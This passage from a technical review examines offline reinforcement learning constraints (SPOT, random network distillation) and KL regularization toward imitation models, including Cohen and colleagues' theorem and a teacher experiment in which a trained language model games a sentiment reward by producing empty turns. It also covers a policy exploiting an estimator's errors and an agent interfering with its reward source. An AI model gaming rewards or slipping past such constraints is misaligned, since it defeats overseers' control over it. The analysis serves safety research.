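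## What offline experiments show about policies trained against a gate

Experiments on density gates usually report how well the trained policy performs, and sometimes how the gate scores the policy's actions. Counting false acceptances would require the true behavior density, which ordinary logs do not contain. The published evidence that gated policies work in simulators is therefore fairly good, but there is only weak evidence on whether the gates accepted the right actions.

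### SPOT on standard benchmarks

SPOT, the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, is a direct test because it trains a policy to raise an explicit density estimate. It fits a conditional variational autoencoder to the log for 100,000 steps, freezes it, and then trains the policy for a million steps with a density penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The rest of the algorithm is TD3, a standard online method with a deterministic policy. SPOT also divides the Q-values by their mean absolute value in each training batch to keep the value and density terms in balance.

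The tests used D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. Nine logs record three robots learning to run or hop. For each robot, the "medium" log comes from one mediocre policy, the "medium-replay" log from an agent that was still learning, and the "medium-expert" log from a mediocre policy and a nearly optimal one. Six more logs, called AntMaze, record a four-legged robot wandering through mazes. To reach the goal, a policy has to join pieces of different logged routes, and it gets a reward only when it arrives.

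SPOT averaged 85.9 on the nine locomotion logs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The best competing method, CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log, averaged 77.6, and plain imitation averaged 51.9. In the mazes, SPOT averaged 59.9, less than the 65.4 averaged by IQL, which never uses value estimates for actions outside the log. TD3+BC, with its squared-distance penalty, averaged 75.3 on locomotion and 20.0 in the mazes. A density penalty can therefore work well in practice, and any errors in SPOT's gate did not ruin these policies.

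However, the choice of $\lambda$ relied on the simulator. For each log, Wu and colleagues tried up to six values, kept the one whose policies performed best, and then ran it again with ten new random seeds. On one walking-robot log, training failed at the two smallest values, and they attribute this failure to a constraint that was too loose. They acknowledge that such extensive testing is impractical in many real applications. For example, a hospital could not choose an insulin policy by trying six of them on patients.

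They also changed parts of the algorithm one at a time. The table shows the resulting scores, averaged over the three medium-expert logs, the other six locomotion logs and the six mazes. SAC is another standard online algorithm whose policy outputs a distribution over actions. SAC normally includes an entropy term that rewards randomness.

| Version | Medium-expert | Other locomotion | Mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
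| SPOT | 99.4 | 79.1 | 59.9 |
| Cloned Gaussian as the estimator | 87.6 | 79.6 | 49.3 |
| SAC with the entropy term | 88.2 | 71.8 | 32.9 |
| SAC without the entropy term | 100.7 | 70.1 | 25.8 |

The cloned Gaussian's locomotion deficit comes entirely from the medium-expert logs. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the Gaussian's inability to represent complex distributions, which is consistent with two different policies having chosen the actions in those logs. But as with the two insulin protocols, the Gaussian could have rejected the expert's actions or accepted actions in the gap between the two groups, and the scores are not enough to tell which error caused the deficit.

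The autoencoder isn't always the better choice. In Han and colleagues' walking-robot experiments, its scores for logged actions were more tightly concentrated than the Gaussian's, so someone looking only at those scores would have missed its problem with perturbed actions.

Wu and colleagues tightened the density bound by averaging over more samples of the hidden variable, but returns on the locomotion logs were similar with 1, 5 and 10 samples. This suggests that the bound's looseness did not limit performance on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about the autoencoder's accuracy.

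The SAC versions used the same density penalty as SPOT but did much worse in the mazes. Without the entropy term, the policy scored zero in all five runs on two of the four larger mazes. With the term, scores on two of the four averaged about 21 and 22, with standard deviations above 36, so a few runs probably succeeded while most did not.

Wu and colleagues blame extrapolation error in both cases. Without the entropy term, the SAC policy quickly became deterministic, and they argue that deterministic policies tend to settle on overestimated actions. TD3's policy is also deterministic, but TD3 adds random noise to the actions in its Q-function targets, which reduces the effect. They argue that with the entropy term, the SAC policy's randomness produces more actions outside the data. They did not test these explanations separately, but the results show that a gate's protection depends on the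 algorithm used with it.

Wu and colleagues also continued SPOT's training online in the mazes, gradually reducing $\lambda$ to a fifth of its initial value. The average score rose from 61.3 to 94.8, although the autoencoder stayed frozen. A frozen gate is evidently less of a problem when new experience can correct the Q-function, but the looser penalty may also explain part of the gain.

### What an average constraint allows

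In symbols, SPOT's step from a requirement on every state to one on their average is

$$\min_s \log\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s) > \log\varepsilon \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s)\big] > \log\varepsilon$$

The difference is large even if the density estimate is perfect. Suppose all logged insulin doses follow the common protocol, which centers on 1.0 units per hour with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is still 0.27. The original requirement keeps the policy's dose between 0.6 and 1.4 in every state.

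Under the average requirement, high densities at some states can pay for low ones at others. The log-density is 0.69 at the center of the protocol and −1.31 at the threshold, a difference of 2.0. If the policy gives the central dose at most states, then at the remaining fraction $p$ of states its log-density can fall below the peak by almost

$$d = \frac{2}{p}$$

For $p = 1\%$, that is a drop of 200, which corresponds to a dose 20 standard deviations from the center. That dose is 5.0, the most the pump can deliver, so the policy could give the maximum dose at just under 1% of logged states and still satisfy the constraint. If a patient's states resembled the logged ones, it would do so nearly five times a day.

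SPOT's final objective is stricter than this in one respect, because its penalty weight is fixed. A sufficiently flexible policy therefore weighs value against density separately at each state, and high density at other states does not reduce the penalty on a remote dose. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 20 higher for the dose of 5.0 than for the central dose. Few overestimates would be that large, since Q-values are scaled to an average absolute value of 1.

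Less extreme doses incur much smaller penalties. A dose of 1.8 is four standard deviations from the center and well outside the permitted range, but its penalty is only 0.8. Overestimating that dose's Q-value by 80% of a typical value could offset this. These penalties also depend on the estimated log-density falling as quickly as the true one. If the autoencoder's score levels off away from the data, the penalties for remote doses will be smaller too.

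### Scoring the policy with its own gate

Wu and colleagues tried to measure how well SPOT satisfies the constraint. They trained policies with four values of $\lambda$, from 0.05 to 0.5, and plotted the estimated log-density of each policy's actions at the logged states. Smaller values of $\lambda$ produced more actions with low density. They then used the 5th percentile of these log-densities as a measure of constraint strength and compared SPOT with five other methods. At a given measured strength, SPOT achieved the highest returns.

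The density in this measurement comes from the same trained autoencoder that SPOT's policy was optimized against. Let $e(s,a)$ be the error in its log-density:

$$\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) = \log\pi_\beta(a|s) + e(s,a)$$

Training pushes the policy toward actions for which the left-hand side is high. Neither the objective nor the measurement depends on whether the true density or the error makes it high.

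One estimator described earlier falsely assigns a density of 0.5 to doses around 4.0. If the policy chose a dose of 4.0 at every state, the measured log-density would be −0.69 everywhere, above the threshold of −1.31. The 5th percentile would also be −0.69, so the policy would appear to satisfy the constraint at every logged state, even though the true log-density of that dose is about −112.

Wu and colleagues measured the density with 500 samples of the hidden variable instead of the one used in training. This measurement is more accurate than the training score but not independent of it, because both are lower bounds on the same autoencoder's log-density, and the 500-sample bound is tighter. Apart from sampling noise, an action that scores well in training will score at least as well in the measurement.

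The 5th percentile also does not reflect how low the log-density falls in the worst 5% of states. A policy that gave the maximum insulin dose in 1% of states and the central dose in the rest would have a 5th percentile equal to the peak log-density, even if the estimator were exact.

Low scores are more informative, because they suggest that the penalty was too weak rather than that the estimator scored unsupported actions too highly. The plot shows low scores for small $\lambda$. The failed runs on the walking-robot log also fit this explanation, since increasing $\lambda$ fixed them. If the autoencoder had been giving unsupported actions high scores, a larger $\lambda$ would have made those actions more attractive.

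The comparison between methods is also uneven. Only SPOT's policy was trained to score well on this autoencoder, so its measured strength is more likely to include errors in its favor. The returns avoid this bias because they come from running the policies in the simulator. They show that SPOT performed well, but not that it did so by staying within the support.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) penalized actions that an autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The average penalty fell smoothly during policy training, which they took as a sign that the agent was avoiding actions outside the data. But the policy was trained to reduce this penalty, so the penalty would also have fallen if the policy had found unsupported actions that the autoencoder happened to reconstruct well.

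A more recent paper, *Beyond Penalization* (2026), describes a method that uses diffusion models to detect actions outside the data. It reports that the share of such actions in batches of 256 falls over policy training on every dataset. This trend is open to the same doubt if the detector that shapes the training also labels the actions.

The paper also divides actions outside the data into beneficial and detrimental. It finds far more beneficial than detrimental actions for the medium and medium-replay logs, and about equal numbers for the medium-expert logs. If that is right, a policy can get high returns while taking many unsupported actions, so returns cannot replace a count of false acceptances.

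### The dispute over random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, produces a novelty score without modeling a density. It starts with a neural network whose weights are random and never change, called the prior. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the prior's outputs on the logged states and actions. The score for any new pair is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs:

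$$b(s,a) = \|f(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the predictor and $\bar f$ is the prior. The error should be small for state-action pairs that resemble the log and large for those that don't. Unlike a normalized behavior density, the error can be high for every action at an unlogged state, so a gate that uses it can reject all of them.

In online learning, RND rewards an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations. Rezaeifar and colleagues proposed subtracting such a score in offline learning, which they call anti-exploration. Subtracting it from the logged rewards would do almost nothing, because logged pairs have low scores by design. They therefore subtract it from the estimated value of the next action, where extrapolation errors enter:

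$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big]$$

"Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration" tested whether random network distillation (RND) could tell logged actions from others before training any policies. The test kept the logged states and replaced the actions with random actions, logged actions plus Gaussian noise, or logged actions from other states. On a walking-robot log, RND gave the replacements nearly the same scores as the logged actions, while the reconstruction error of a conditional autoencoder was mostly higher for the replacements. The paper concluded that RND was not discriminative enough and used the autoencoder instead. The resulting agent averaged 50.3 on twelve locomotion logs and 42.6 on hand-manipulation tasks, compared with 52.3 and 40.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL).

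In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same robot with random and noisy actions and got the opposite result. Random network distillation (RND) separated both from the logged actions about as well as disagreement among 25 trained Q-networks did.

Nikulin and colleagues looked for the cause in the code that Rezaeifar and colleagues had released, where the predictor had two fewer layers than the prior. Nikulin and colleagues gave both networks four layers. A predictor that is too small may be unable to reproduce the prior even on the logged data, so familiar pairs also get high errors and can't be separated from unfamiliar ones. But the earlier paper does not list the RND settings behind its published results, so Nikulin and colleagues do not treat this explanation as established.

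Nikulin and colleagues report that a predictor larger than the prior sometimes reproduced the prior's outputs on unfamiliar inputs as well. A gate based on prediction error would wrongly accept those inputs. They kept the two networks the same depth to avoid this.

### A score that the policy could not minimize

RND passed the detection test, but the first policies Nikulin and colleagues trained with it performed poorly. On logs from the walking and hopping robots, these policies scored below CQL and well below SAC-N, which uses large ensembles of Q-networks.

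To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the Q-function and trained a policy only to reduce the RND score, keeping SAC's entropy term. Logged actions have the lowest scores by design, so the policy should have learned to imitate them. They tested this on the medium logs of three robots, with three random seeds each, and compared several ways of combining the state and action inside the prior.

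With every design but one, the policy's actions kept scoring much higher than the logged actions. The policy's actions sometimes moved further from the logged ones during training. The failed designs included the usual one, concatenation, which joins the state and action into a single input vector. RND had passed the detection test with concatenation.

The exception was feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. A FiLM prior processes the action through its layers and uses the state to rescale and shift the result:

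$$u(s)\odot h(a) + v(s)$$

where $h(a)$ is a vector of intermediate values computed from the action, $u(s)$ and $v(s)$ are vectors computed from the state, and $\odot$ multiplies them component by component. With this prior, the policy reduced the score to about the level of the logged actions and successfully imitated the behavior policy.

Nikulin and colleagues then restored the Q-function. With the FiLM prior, their method averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion logs, compared with 84.4 for SAC-N, which can need up to 500 Q-networks, and 73.6 for CQL. Their method averaged 76.6 in the mazes. They tuned the penalty weight for each log in the simulator, as was done with SPOT. The method's averages come from four random seeds. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) cite lower averages from ten seeds, 82.6 for locomotion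 and 60.9 for the mazes.

The predictor's design also affected the scores. With the same FiLM prior, the average on six logs ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending on how the predictor combined the state and action.

A detector's accuracy on random or noise-perturbed actions thus does not predict how it will behave when a policy is optimized against it. The accuracy test measures only the score's value at actions chosen without reference to the score, while gradient training depends on the score's slope and the location of its low points. A step-shaped score could separate logged actions perfectly but give the policy no slope to follow. A smooth score that classifies 99.9% of random actions correctly could still lead the policy to the wrong actions if it has one false low point.

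The RND experiments demonstrate only the first of these problems, that a policy can fail to train against an accurate detector. They don't show a policy finding the detector's false acceptances, because the failed policies chose actions with high novelty scores, which the detector was still marking as unfamiliar. The test also had no Q-function to draw the policy toward unsupported actions with high estimated values, so it did not examine the argument that optimization leads a policy to a gate's errors.

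In one part of their experiment, Nikulin and colleagues avoided the SPOT study's circular measurement by recording the distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones, which does not depend on the RND score. With FiLM, both the score and this distance fell, so the policy had not simply found unfamiliar actions with low scores. They did not report this distance for policies trained with a Q-function, where false acceptances would matter most.

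Trainability matters less when a method chooses among finished candidates instead of following a gradient. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a similar prediction error to penalize unfamiliar answers when picking the best of several samples from a language model. The selection needs only the error's value for each answer, so an uneven slope does not affect it, though false acceptances still can.

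### Experiments with known behavior

There is little direct evidence on whether policies trained against a gate exploit its false acceptances. A direct test would use an artificial behavior policy with a known density, count the unsupported actions that the gate accepts, and then count such actions among those chosen by a policy trained against the gate. A few experiments include parts of this test, but none reports both counts.

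*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to supplying the first count. It fits four kinds of behavior model to samples from a mixture of four Gaussians, whose density is known exactly. The single Gaussian's density peaks at the center of the four groups, where the true density is almost zero. The variational autoencoder finds the four groups but also generates a noticeable number of samples outside them, and its ELBO differs considerably from the true density. The diffusion model generates good samples, but its ELBO barely separates the groups. Only the normalizing flow generates good samples and tracks the density closely.

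This is evidence that a model can imitate behavior well while scoring it badly. It also makes SPOT's results harder to interpret, since SPOT relies on an autoencoder's ELBO and still earned high returns. The densities in the benchmark logs may be easier to estimate, or the returns may not depend much on accurate scores. The mixture experiment compares the models before any policy optimization, so it doesn't show which explanation is right or how often a trained policy would choose the empty center.

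Yang and colleagues tested RND against known counts instead of a known density. Counts are closer to what support means for value estimation. They built a dataset with 100 categories in which the first category appears once, the second twice, and so on. A good novelty score should fall as the count $n$ rises, ideally in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The RND score followed the counts only loosely. In a related test on 100 randomly generated datasets, the KL divergence between the distribution of scores and the ideal distribution averaged 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for the modified version that Yang and colleagues propose.

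The modified version has several random priors instead of one. Each time an example occurs in training, the algorithm picks one prior at random as the target, so the best prediction after $n$ occurrences is the average of $n$ random draws. Consider a single output, and let $\mu$ be the mean of the priors' outputs for that example and $B_2$ the mean of their squares. The expected square of the best prediction $f_*$ is then $\mu^2 + (B_2-\mu^2)/n$, which gives

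$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_*^2-\mu^2}{B_2-\mu^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

The network can therefore estimate how often an example appeared without a table of counts. But the derivation applies only to examples in the data. For a state and action absent from the log, the network's prediction is an extrapolation. If it happens to equal $\mu$, the estimate of $1/n$ is zero, as if the log contained infinitely many copies of that pair. The full score adds the squared distance between the prediction and $\mu$, which is also zero in this case. The 100-category test could not reveal such an error because every category was in the data. It also involved no policy training.

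Nikulin and colleagues' toy problem is the best suited to a full test. It has four states, each with 4,096 two-dimensional actions drawn uniformly from a square in a different corner of the action space. The support at each state is exactly that square, so an action's coordinates determine whether it is supported.

Nikulin and colleagues used the problem to map the direction in which the RND score falls at each point. With concatenation, the directions were noisy and pointed toward the correct square only from nearby. With FiLM, the directions changed smoothly and pointed toward the correct square from everywhere in the action space. They caution against general conclusions from such a small example. Measuring exploitation would also require a Q-function that overestimates some actions outside the squares, and a count of how often a policy trained on both the Q-values and the RND score chooses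 an outside action that the gate accepts.

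## Regularizing to an imitation model: theory and language-model evidence

Some of the closest evidence on whether a policy can exploit an imitator's errors comes from language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers first train the model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward its text earns, often with a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the imitator.

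Unlike an offline learner, this policy generates new text during training and receives a reward for it. But the imitator is trained on a fixed log, and the reward often comes from a model fitted to a fixed set of human judgments. Both have to extrapolate to text unlike their data, as a density estimator and a Q-function do. Because tokens are discrete, the imitator gives probabilities instead of densities, and these do not depend on a choice of coordinates.

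### A price on improbable actions

Let $\pi_\beta$ be the demonstrator, meaning the behavior policy that produced the log, and let $\hat\pi_\beta$ be the imitator. The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the new policy and the imitator from the expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta)$$

The divergence has two parts:

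$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)\big] - \mathbb{H}[\pi]$$

The first part of the KL penalty is the same penalty on improbable actions that SPOT uses, and the second rewards the policy for staying random. KL regularization is therefore a soft constraint. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it penalizes the policy for raising the probability of responses to which the imitation model assigns low probability. The penalty becomes infinite, and so rules out a response, only when the imitation model assigns that response a probability of exactly zero. Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the penalty is finite for every response.

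If a policy always takes the same action, and the imitator gives that action probability $p$, the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is $-\ln p$ nats. For an action with a probability of 1%, that is 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows a response with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats allows one with a probability of about 1 in 485 million.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

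Suppose the demonstrator never gives the maximum insulin dose in some state, but the imitator assigns it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good fit, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta) = -\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But this policy gives the maximum dose in 1% of its decisions in that state, so its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

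Cohen and colleagues prove the general version using an example with a single yes-or-no action. The demonstrator never takes the action, while the imitator and the new policy each take it with probability $\varepsilon/2$, where $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$. The demonstrator and the new policy are then both within $\varepsilon$ of the imitator, but the divergence from the new policy to the demonstrator is infinite, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

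Training and regularization use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta)$, which averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it barely increases when the imitator puts a little probability on actions the demonstrator never takes. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta)$, which averages over the new policy's actions. For a policy that always gives the maximum dose, the penalty is 4.6 nats under the imitator but would be infinite under the demonstrator's own probabilities.

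Replacing KL with total variation distance may make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If that distance is limited to 0.01, a policy can still move 1% of its probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes, even if the imitator is perfect. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the estimated objective become more likely. KL regularization to a perfect imitator would at least keep the probability of actions the demonstrator never takes at zero.

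### Simple behavior after an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns how much probability a careful imitator must assign to behavior that the demonstrator would never show. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian that considers every computer program that could generate the demonstrator's actions. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs are treated as more plausible at first. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that predict the demonstrator's actions well, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

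In the theorem, a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and the policy can depend on all of it. An event $E$ is a set of histories, such as those in which the glucose sensor has just read above 400. The event is unprecedented if it has not happened before. The utility function $U$ scores a complete history between 0 and 1. It only approximates what the designers want, so a policy with a nearly perfect score may be dangerous. The complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

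Suppose that an unprecedented event has just happened. For any target value below the best achievable one, there is a policy that beats the target and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\beta) \le \Delta\ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

The divergence here covers the whole remaining run, whatever observations follow. The number $c$ is the target value multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far, and a search for the policy uses it to decide when to stop. The constant $d$ covers the code for that search. It does not depend on the event, the length of the run or the amount of data. (The 2024 preprint states a looser bound, $\Delta/\log 2$, but its proof supports this one.)

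The proof modifies each program in the imitator's collection. The modified version behaves like the original until $E$ happens, then switches to the policy that pursues $U$. In the insulin example, one program might always follow the PID controller. Its modified version follows the controller until glucose first exceeds 400, then gives whatever doses maximize $U$. If the log contains no reading above 400, the two programs fit it equally well, however long it is.

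The modified program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the original, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Summing over all the modified programs shows that the imitator puts at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total weight on the switch. It therefore gives any sequence of future actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. The policy's total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the run is then at most $\Delta$ bits.

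The argument resembles the earlier point that the training loss has no term for states absent from the log, with the further claim that an open-minded imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behavior. Many policies that pursue $U$ are simple in the sense that a short program can specify a search for the actions that maximize $U$, even if the resulting actions look complicated.

More demonstrations help very little. They make the simplest events familiar, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. After a million steps, for example, the arrival of step one billion is still unprecedented and very easy to describe. A policy can imitate until such an event without using any of its budget, then use all of it.

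### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can exist with only a small regularization penalty, but a training algorithm still has to find it. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent capable enough to recognize that it could get maximum reward by interfering with the people or equipment that assign the reward. The theorem also measures value using the imitator's predictions of the environment, so a policy that is nearly optimal by that measure may do worse in reality.

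The size of $\Delta$ matters too. Even a compact program for search and Bayesian prediction might need a few hundred bits, although Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small. If $\Delta$ is 300 bits, the bound is about 208 nats, far above a total budget of 20. The bound is more worrying when designers set the penalty per step, because an allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 208 nats after about 20,800 steps, or 43 days of insulin decisions. Constraining the total over the whole run is therefore safer than constraining the average per step.

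Solomonoff induction is not computable, so no practical estimator performs it. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its preference for short programs, which gives the theorem some relevance to large language models. The theorem is less relevant to a cloned Gaussian whose variance has collapsed. Such a model leaves almost no probability for alternatives to its predicted mean, so its false acceptances come from misplaced confidence rather than the appropriate uncertainty that causes them in the theorem.

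### A teacher that stops replying

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The openly available model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the imitator for the teacher. After each student reply, a separate classifier scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as a reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so the teacher's total reward depended on how many student replies fit into the conversation as well as how positive they were.

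An ordinary KL penalty was difficult to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, but a penalty strong enough to restrain it prevented it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that enforces a total KL budget for each conversation. They gradually raised the budget during training to a final value of 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

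With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty turns. The student then tended to reply with empty turns too, which have neutral sentiment and earn a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect this reward many times. It also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or ensure that every turn was empty, but it used most of its budget to make empty turns more likely.

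Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further empty replies added little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token fell, but the policy did not become any more like a normal teacher.

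GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 nats against the imitator | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the imitator | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experiment shows that a policy can shift from imitation to simple, repetitive behavior within a modest KL budget. Whether this behavior is a false acceptance depends on how often real teachers act that way. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the policy is more than 10 nats from the demonstrators, even though it is within 10 nats of the imitator. Their claim is plausible,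 but it rests on a judgment about the data rather than a count.

The experiment also leaves one premise of the theorem untested, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The theorem assumes that nearly optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but it is simple for a different reason. The results therefore support the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior in an imitator, but not the claim that dangerous, highly capable behavior would be as easy to amplify.

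### KL penalties in current training

It is no longer safe to say that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized, as the abstract of the version Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 does. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale training methods from 2025 that work without a KL penalty. One assigns rewards by rule for reasoning tasks, and the other allows large departures from the initial model when they improve its reasoning. The paper treats KL control as a last resort because it limits how far a policy can optimize a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

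A small penalty can still be useful. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, used a penalty coefficient of only 0.005 for its 7-billion-parameter models. Removing the penalty barely changed the reward curves during training but made the policies much less varied. Scores on recorded data also predicted success in live tasks better for models trained with the penalty. These results show more stable training and more reliable offline evaluation, which is compatible with the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe.

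### Taking the minimum over plausible models

In place of an ordinary Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues recommend one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had proposed earlier. An ordinary Bayesian averages the predictions of its candidate models, so an action keeps some probability if any of them considers it possible. The pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability instead:

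$$\hat\pi_\alpha(a|h) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha(h)} m(a|h)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\mathcal{M}_\alpha(h)$ is the set of models the imitator retains. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.

The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action with the probability that is left over. Suppose that three models remain plausible at an unusual glucose reading:

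| Model | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

An equally weighted average would give the high dose a probability of 0.2. Because two plausible models assign it zero probability, the pessimistic imitator rules it out and requests help 60% of the time. At a familiar reading, the remaining models would nearly agree, so the imitator would seldom request help. Since its probabilities need not add up to 1, it also avoids the earlier problem of a uniform density that passes every action at an unlogged state, provided the plausible models disagree there.

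The guarantee has a short proof. Let $w$ be the initial weight of the model that exactly matches the demonstrator. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the matching model stays in the plausible set forever. The minimum over the set can then never exceed the demonstrator's own probability, so for every policy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

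Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, so a policy that might take such an action exceeds every finite budget. This removes the failure in the yes-or-no example.

The imitator also asks for help less often over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the sum of $\theta_t^3$ over an infinite run is finite. This does not guarantee a finite number of requests. For example, $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies the condition, but an imitator that asked at this rate would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and never stop asking.

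Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's preferences. A client quits if the choices clearly stop matching that client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator requested help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps require a restaurant, so it requested help with roughly 4% of the choices. The example favors the method because the true preferences are among the models and the imitator can consider them all.

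### The cost of asking

Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. The full method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base for reinforcement learning. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Taking the minimum over the ensemble does not correct an error that every network shares.

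The imitator may also rule out too many actions. In the extreme case, the plausible models disagree so much that the minimum probability across them is zero for every action, and no policy can act within a finite budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the policy decline to act, though someone then has to take over. They also suggest giving an interrupted run a utility of zero, which encourages the policy to act whenever the constraint allows.

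In offline learning, this dependence on a person is a bigger problem. The guarantee on divergence can still apply to an imitator fitted to a fixed log, but the bound on requests depends on the imitator learning from each answer. If a hospital deployed a frozen imitator, the same unfamiliar glucose pattern could trigger requests indefinitely.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Cohen and colleagues' plan works only until someone wants a system to do what the demonstrators could not. Another replied that if the designers can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The first person to respond to that said rewards may extend further, since a cure for malaria is easy to reward even if the steps toward it look nothing like what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they expect their approach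 to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible performance.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is a later proposal that relies less on imitation. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward, $-L$, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that it could lose far more than it could gain from an untried scheme. With $L = 100$, a scheme with a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of −100 has an expected reward of −0.01, which is worse than a reliable 0.9. When the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes control.

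Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor in the long run, while consulting mentors less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never causes a simple, checkable kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This addresses the weakness in the earlier theorem, where the policy could exploit a simple unprecedented event. The approach still requires a safe mentor who can take over.

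### Reward-model over-optimization

In the teacher experiment, the reward was a poor description of good teaching from the start. More often, developers learn the reward from people's preferences, and the learned reward becomes unreliable as the policy changes. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model $R$ so that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

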